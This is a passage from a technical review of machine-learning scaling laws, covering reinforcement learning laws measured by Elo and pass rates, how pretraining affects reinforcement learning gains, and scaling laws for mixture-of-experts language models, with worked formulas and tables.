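These coefficients matter for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. Cotra used the human brain as a "biological anchor" to estimate how many parameters a transformative system would need, then used scaling laws for the best model size to estimate the compute needed to train it.

Hilton and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had exponents in a similar range to language and image generation, but its coefficients varied by orders of magnitude. Cotra had assumed that data requirements grow in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which also accounts for sparse and noisy rewards. The MNIST result supports this assumption only when the horizon is long enough for the intercept to be negligible, and it is unclear whether realistic tasks have horizons that long.

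The forecast also extrapolates a long way, so small errors in the exponent matter. If model size N grows with compute C as C^x, then compute grows as N^(1/x). Making a model a million times larger takes 10^12 times the compute if x is 0.5, but only about 80 million times if x is 0.76.

Cotra's main forecast put the arrival of artificial general intelligence around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, though most of the assumptions critics challenged have held up.

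### Why intrinsic performance cannot predict a new score

The 2023 law can extrapolate to model sizes that nobody has trained. In StarPilot's hard mode, it predicts that an infinitely wide model would match the largest model's final score with about half the interactions. It can't predict a score that no model in the family has reached, because researchers need existing runs to convert between score and compute. A developer with a bigger budget can use the law to choose a model size, but not to predict how well the agent will play.

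A few environments have another measure that does improve smoothly. In CoinRun, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law in intrinsic performance, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.48 for the two difficulty modes. In competitive games, Elo scores, which researchers compute from wins and losses, also improve smoothly. A player rated Δ points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

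*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured Elo scores in Hex, a two-player game that works on boards of any size. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Laws fitted to small boards predicted results on larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A model trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute for searching ahead during a game.

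Jones noted that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of games. The same is true in a toy game where the highest random number wins and each player's number of draws is proportional to its compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses such independent sampling as a reference, since it gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. The Hex slope is a little steeper and implies a win rate of about 70% for twice the compute.

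Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that these are power laws in playing strength, because an Elo score is proportional to the logarithm of strength.

### Elo scores for a single player

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended Elo scores to single-player games. They ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 held-out levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win. They converted the resulting win rates to Elo scores and set random play to zero. The margin of a win has no effect, so uneven scoring matters much less.

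For StarPilot, runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs gave

Elo = 240.97·log10(C) − 3186

At 10^19 FLOPs, the law predicts an Elo score of about 1,392, but the actual run reached 1,312. An agent 80 points stronger would win about 61% of levels against it, compared with 50% for an equal agent. The law adds 240.97 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so 80 points correspond to 0.33 powers of ten, and the run scored only what the law predicts for less than half its compute.

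In Craftax, a harder survival game, the prediction at 10^19 FLOPs was also about 80 Elo points too high. The curves may be flattening. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, agents of the predicted best size gained 210 points in StarPilot and 123 in Craftax, whereas the fitted slopes imply 241 and 224. Elo still worked much better than average score. Curves fitted to average score extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and did not fit even the smaller runs in Craftax.

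Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size, measured in operations per frame, grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. They trained separate models at each budget, with learning rates and batch sizes predicted by their own scaling laws, which avoids a main weakness of the 2023 study by Hilton's group. That group had found exponents of 0.65 and 0.54 for the two modes of StarPilot, and from 0.40 to 0.80 across all environments. The newer values are both within 0.07 of Chinchilla's 0.5. This somewhat supports the suspicion that careful measurement would bring the exponents closer together, but the newer values come from only two games and one training algorithm.

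The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, while the previous best published result was 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames and the earlier agent used 4 billion, so the comparison does not show that the new agent learns more from each frame.

An Elo score measures an agent relative to the other agents in the comparison, so a developer can't work out from a predicted Elo of 1,392 how many points the agent will score in the game.

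### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

In Craftax, the best model size fell over part of the compute range, against the overall trend. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 FLOPs, the smaller did better at 3×10^14, and the larger was ahead again by 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's first level. Agents initially learn to fight enemies, which is easier than finding the way into the dungeon below. Entering the dungeon brings more reward and does not require fighting on that level, so agents that learn to enter it stop fighting. They can then reuse the capacity they had used for fighting, which reduces the advantage of a larger model. At equal compute, the smaller model has also seen more frames.

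In the agents' records, success at entering the dungeon rose while success at fighting fell, which fits this explanation. The group did not test the explanation by changing the game's rules. They compare the effect to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They also doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

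Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve pretrained language models, often on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so a scaling law that predicts it will rise without limit must eventually fail.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems:

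R = R_0 + (A − R_0)/[1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R_0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. ScaleRL, the group's recommended training recipe, had a B of about 2, so going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about nine times the compute.

An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training correctly predicted the model's performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data put the performance ceiling at 1.0, or at 0.74 if the fit left out more of the early training. The S-shaped curve put it at 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

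The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But in the full ScaleRL recipe, reversing any single design choice had little effect on the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient.

Many runs are too short to show where the curve levels off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore used a straight-line approximation to the S-shaped curve:

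R = R_ref + b·log10(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from ten times the compute. The approximation works only over a limited range. When B is 2, a straight line that matches the S-curve at its midpoint reaches the ceiling at 2.7 times C_mid, where the model has made only 88% of the possible gain.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued to step 350. The version of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The version trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning.

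The same paper derives both laws as local approximations to a simplified model in which training makes successful reasoning strategies more likely. A close fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence for either law.

The tests on language models cover much shorter extrapolations than the Elo tests:

| Study | Law | Largest compute tested, relative to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, two games | Elo | 100 times |
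| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | S-shaped | 2 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, mixture-of-experts model | S-shaped | 2.8 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Both | Nearly 2 times |

For a fixed language model, a compute budget can go into more attempts at each problem, more problems per update or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. Extra attempts made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare correct solutions on hard ones.

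### How pretraining affects the gain

Two models given the same reinforcement learning can perform very differently because of their pretraining. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

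Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20. But a model with lower pretraining loss may simply start with a higher pass rate, rather than gain more from reinforcement learning. The gain from ten times more reinforcement learning, b, was more closely tied to the number of pretraining tokens, and its correlation with the logarithm of that number was 0.84. Model size had a weaker effect.

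The group saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. That experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data, because the two changed together.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that pretraining data mattered more than model size. A model with four billion parameters started with a higher score on a mathematics test than a model with one billion, but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. The extra text was closely related to the test, so its subject may have mattered more than its quantity.

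## Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time

Most of the laws so far measure a model's size with one number, N. This works for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, because N determines both how much the model can store and how much computation each token takes. A mixture-of-experts model, also called a routed model, contains many parallel sub-networks (experts) but uses only a few for each token, so how much it can store and how much computation each token takes can vary separately.

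### How a routed layer works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A routed layer replaces the feed-forward block with E experts, usually feed-forward blocks themselves. It handles a token in four steps:

1. A small network called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector, x.
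2. The layer selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert i computes an output, f_i(x).
4. The layer multiplies each output by a weight g_i(x), which comes from the scores, and adds the results.

The weights also make the router trainable, because they change smoothly with the scores and the training algorithm can use those changes to adjust the router. The choice of experts alone wouldn't be enough, since a small change in the scores usually leaves it the same.

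If nothing prevents it, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold the heavily used experts become overloaded. To spread tokens out, developers add a penalty for uneven use or adjust the router's scores. They often also cap the number of tokens each expert processes per batch, and tokens over the cap skip the layer.

If each token uses only one expert (K = 1) and each expert is as large as the block it replaces, a token takes almost the same computation as in a dense model, while the total number of parameters grows with the number of experts, E. The numbers of active and total parameters don't fully determine the computation per token, because part of attention's computation involves no parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore count computation per token separately in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts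 Architecture Optimization*. Three of their models took nearly the same computation per token but had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters.

### A law in base size and number of experts

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. They used six base sizes from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, counting only the parameters that process any one token. For each base size, they trained a dense model and routed models with 2 to 512 experts, using three routing methods. Each routed layer sent each token to one expert.

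The first method, S-BASE, trains a router and then reassigns tokens so that each expert receives a similar number of them. RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the probability the model gives the correct next token. HASH has no trained router. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by E, the number of experts, and uses the remainder to pick an expert.

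The group built their law in three steps. If the benefit of more experts did not depend on base size, the loss would follow separate power laws in N and E (all logarithms here are to base 10):

log L = a·log N + b·log E + d

But the measured slope b moved towards zero as models grew. With S-BASE it was −0.035 at 15 million parameters and −0.019 at 1.3 billion, so doubling the number of experts cut the loss by 2.4% in the smaller model and 1.3% in the larger. The group therefore added an interaction term:

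log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

The slope for experts is now b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c is positive, extra experts help less as N grows. Adding the c·log N term reduced the typical error on held-out S-BASE models by a quarter.

The curves also bent at very small and very large numbers of experts. In the third step, the group replaced E with a saturated count, Ê:

1/Ê = 1/[E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^(−1)] + 1/E_max

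Ê equals E_start when there is one expert and approaches E_max as the number of experts grows. Using Ê improved the fit only slightly, but it stops the law from predicting unlimited gains from adding experts. Like Kaplan's law, this law has no irreducible loss term.

### Effective parameter count

The effective parameter count, N̄, is the size of a dense model that would reach the same loss as a given routed model. Setting the loss of a dense model of size N̄ equal to that of a routed model with base size N gives

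log N̄ = [(a + c·log Ê)·log N + b·(log Ê − log E_start)] / (a + c·log E_start)

For S-BASE, a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009, E_start = 1.847 and E_max = 314.478. With 128 experts, Ê is about 91. For a base size of 5 million, log N is 6.70, and the formula becomes

log N̄ = (−0.0644 × 6.70 − 0.108 × 1.69) / (−0.0796) ≈ 7.71

The routed model therefore matches a dense model of about 52 million parameters. Clark and colleagues give 55 million, and rounding in the printed coefficients is enough to explain the difference. The same calculation at other base sizes shows how the advantage shrinks:

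| Base size | Effective size with 128 experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 52 million | 10 |
| 370 million | 1.7 billion | 4.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 155 billion | 1.6 |

Only the middle two base sizes fall within the range of the experiments.

The effective size also depends on the test. A model with a base size of 110 million parameters and 32 experts was equivalent to a dense model with 370 million parameters on the validation text, 284 million on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) and 535 million on The Pile, a large text collection.

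### The size at which routing should stop helping

Experts stop helping when their slope, b + c·log N, reaches zero. This happens at N = 10^(−b/c). The printed values of b and c are rounded, and using them instead of the exact ones changes the answer considerably:

| Method | b | c | Reported cutoff | Cutoff from rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | −0.108 | 0.009 | 937 billion | 1,000 billion |
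| RL-R | −0.126 | 0.012 | 85 billion | 32 billion |
| HASH | −0.136 | 0.012 | 83 billion | 215 billion |

A change in the third decimal place can move the cutoff severalfold, because −b/c is an exponent. The cutoffs are 60 to 700 times the largest base size in the fit.

The fixed number of training tokens is a more serious problem. The 130 billion tokens amount to about 8,700 per parameter for the smallest model and 100 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but would be only 0.14 for one with 937 billion. Chinchilla used 20. A model that is short of data gains little from extra capacity of any kind, so some of the decline that appears in the law as an effect of size may come from a lack of data.

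Clark's group saw signs of this when they trained 15-million-parameter models on four times as many tokens. The loss fell by 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts. They expected the cutoffs to rise with more training. They trained one RL-R model with a base size of about 7 billion parameters, and it still clearly beat its dense counterpart.

Jakub Krajewski and colleagues challenged the cutoff in 2024. They varied training length and expert size, and found that routed models beat dense ones at every compute budget, according to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Abnar's group also found that the benefit of using more experts did not shrink between 3×10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs when they chose the best model size and amount of data for each budget. Neither result rules out a cutoff at some larger scale, but little evidence remains for the 2022 cutoffs.

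Fixed training settings may also have made large numbers of experts look worse. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, ran 1,800 training runs to find the best learning rate and batch size. If A is the share of experts active for each token, they found

best learning rate ∝ C^(γ_1)·A^(δ_1)

best batch size ∝ D^(γ_2)·A^(δ_2)

where δ_1 is positive and δ_2 is negative. Sparser models therefore need lower learning rates and larger batches. The likely reason is that each expert receives only a share A of the batch, which makes its updates noisier. Clark's group used batches of about 524,000 tokens throughout, so with 512 experts each one received only about 1,000 tokens per step.

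### A law in sparsity

Abnar and colleagues define sparsity, S, as the share of experts left unused for a given token. Their law adds two terms to the Chinchilla law, with N now standing for total parameters:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ·N^γ] + e

The fitted exponents are α = 0.596, β = 0.395, λ = −0.167, δ = 0.160 and γ = 0.160. The other constants are a = 16,612.5, b = 5,455.67, c = 0.4598, d = 17.26 and e = 0.94.

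Suppose a developer adds experts but keeps the number of active parameters and training tokens the same. Training compute hardly changes. The fourth term also stays nearly constant, because δ and γ are almost equal and (1 − S)·N is roughly the number of active parameters. The first term falls because N has grown, and the third falls because λ is negative. Under this law, more sparsity is therefore always better, ignoring the memory needed to store parameters.

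At a fixed budget, the best model becomes larger in total but uses fewer parameters for each token. Minimising the formula at 10^20 FLOPs, with (1 − S)·N as the number of active parameters, gives these optima:

| | Dense | 95% of experts unused |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.64 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.64 billion | 0.37 billion |
| Training tokens | 26 billion | 45 billion |
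| Predicted loss | 2.59 | 2.32 |

The active parameter count is too low for the sparse model because every token also uses the attention blocks, but the measured optima moved in the same directions.

If memory limits the total number of parameters, an intermediate level of sparsity works best. Too little sparsity raises the compute needed per token, so the model trains on fewer tokens, while too much leaves too few active parameters. The best sparsity rises with total size and generally falls as the compute budget grows. (The paper's discussion section says it rises with the budget, but the main results and appendix both show it falling.) Below about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most budgets.

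The law is less reliable at extreme sparsity. It explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% among held-out models with 98% of their experts unused. A lower loss also doesn't always improve performance equally. At the same pretraining loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they use less computation per token.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a similar law to about 150 runs, but defined sparsity as the share of parameters left unused. Their λ is positive, so the third term rises with sparsity instead of falling. Both laws still predict that sparser models are better over the tested range, so the sign of this term is weak evidence about why sparsity helps. Sarkar, Tang and Zha also note that their data cannot determine λ in isolation.

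The law also includes granularity, G, which is the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. Its fourth term is divided by G^0.95, so halving the width of each expert nearly halves that term. In the training runs, smaller experts lowered the loss up to G = 4, but at G = 8 the loss flattened or rose slightly.

### Memory and hardware

Counting only FLOPs ignores the memory that chips need to store unused parameters. Jan Ludziejewski and colleagues included memory in a 2025 scaling law. According to Sarkar and colleagues, adding experts kept improving the loss at the same computation per token, so memory set the practical limit on their number. Ludziejewski and colleagues also argued that a routed model can use memory more efficiently than a dense one.

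Sparse models also run more slowly for the same number of useful operations, because chips must exchange tokens and small experts don't use a chip's full capacity. Sarkar's group estimated this slowdown for clusters of Nvidia B200 chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design in their comparison took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long as the one with the largest.

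These overheads change which sparsity is best. With a fixed number of FLOPs, the predicted loss was lowest at 98.5% sparsity, the edge of the tested range. When the budget was instead 32 chips for five days, the best sparsity was lower, and its predicted loss was 0.031 below that of the 98.5% design. For larger clusters and longer runs, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no steady trend.

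The group then trained four of their candidate designs, and the measured speeds followed the predicted order. At equal FLOPs, a model with 126 billion total parameters initially had a lower loss than one with 250 billion. But the larger model ran faster, so it reached a lower loss than the smaller one much earlier when the group compared them by hardware time. The two losses were very close, so this test supports the predicted speeds more strongly than the predicted best sparsity. The results may differ on other chips and software.

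Wan and colleagues found that the loss barely changed when total parameters were between 18 and 25 times active parameters, so developers may have some freedom in choosing a design. Every model in their experiments used 8 of 288 experts, and the ratio changed only because they moved computation between the experts and the rest of the network. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that more sparsity helps.

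### Using the laws to design a model

According to Sarkar and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, used a sparsity law that holds the number of active parameters fixed, and separately tuned the model for their hardware.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. At each of several compute budgets, they fixed the computation per token and varied the number of experts. Sparser designs generally had a lower loss, but at the smallest budgets the sparsest design was slightly worse than the next sparsest. The advantage of sparser designs grew with the budget, which is the opposite of the trend in the 2022 law, though the type of model also differs.

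Other choices depended less on scale. Models performed best when each expert was between an eighth and a quarter as wide as the model's internal representation, and when a third of the active expert capacity was in a shared expert that processes every token.

The best amount of data grew as C^0.525, slightly faster than the best computation per token, which grew as C^0.475. Sparsity may be part of the reason data grew faster. Zhu's group cite earlier work on ordinary next-token models by Changxin Tian and colleagues, who found a data exponent of 0.458 for dense models and 0.491 for routed ones. With ten times the compute, the best amount of data would be 3.1 times as large for a routed model, compared with 2.9 times for a dense one.

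Guided by these results, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on 23.5 trillion tokens. On several benchmarks, it approached Qwen3, a next-token model with the same total and active size, after training on about 65% as much data. This shows that the design works, but not that its sparsity was optimal. Training took roughly 4×10^23 FLOPs, about 4,000 times the largest budget in the experiments on how to divide compute between model size and data.

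### Repeated data

Adding experts is most attractive when there is plenty of new text to train on. Clark and colleagues saw no overfitting, but they drew their 130 billion training tokens from a collection of several trillion. Sarkar's group also went through its data only once. Both groups' scaling laws therefore can't predict what happens when a developer has to repeat data.

Training on repeated data may work less well for routed models than for dense ones, since routed models have more parameters for the same computation and can use them to memorise examples. Khandelwal and colleagues used only routed models in their multimodal experiments, so their results can't show how much this contributed to the low value of repeated images.

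Theory gives a limited reason to expect a problem. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives an upper bound on a routed model's error. With M experts, of which k process each token, routing adds a penalty to this bound proportional to k·log(eM/k)/n, where e is the base of natural logarithms and n is the number of independent training examples. Repeating an example doesn't increase n, so it doesn't reduce the penalty. But the penalty grows slowly with the number of experts, and because the bound covers the worst case, it may greatly overstate the harm in practice.
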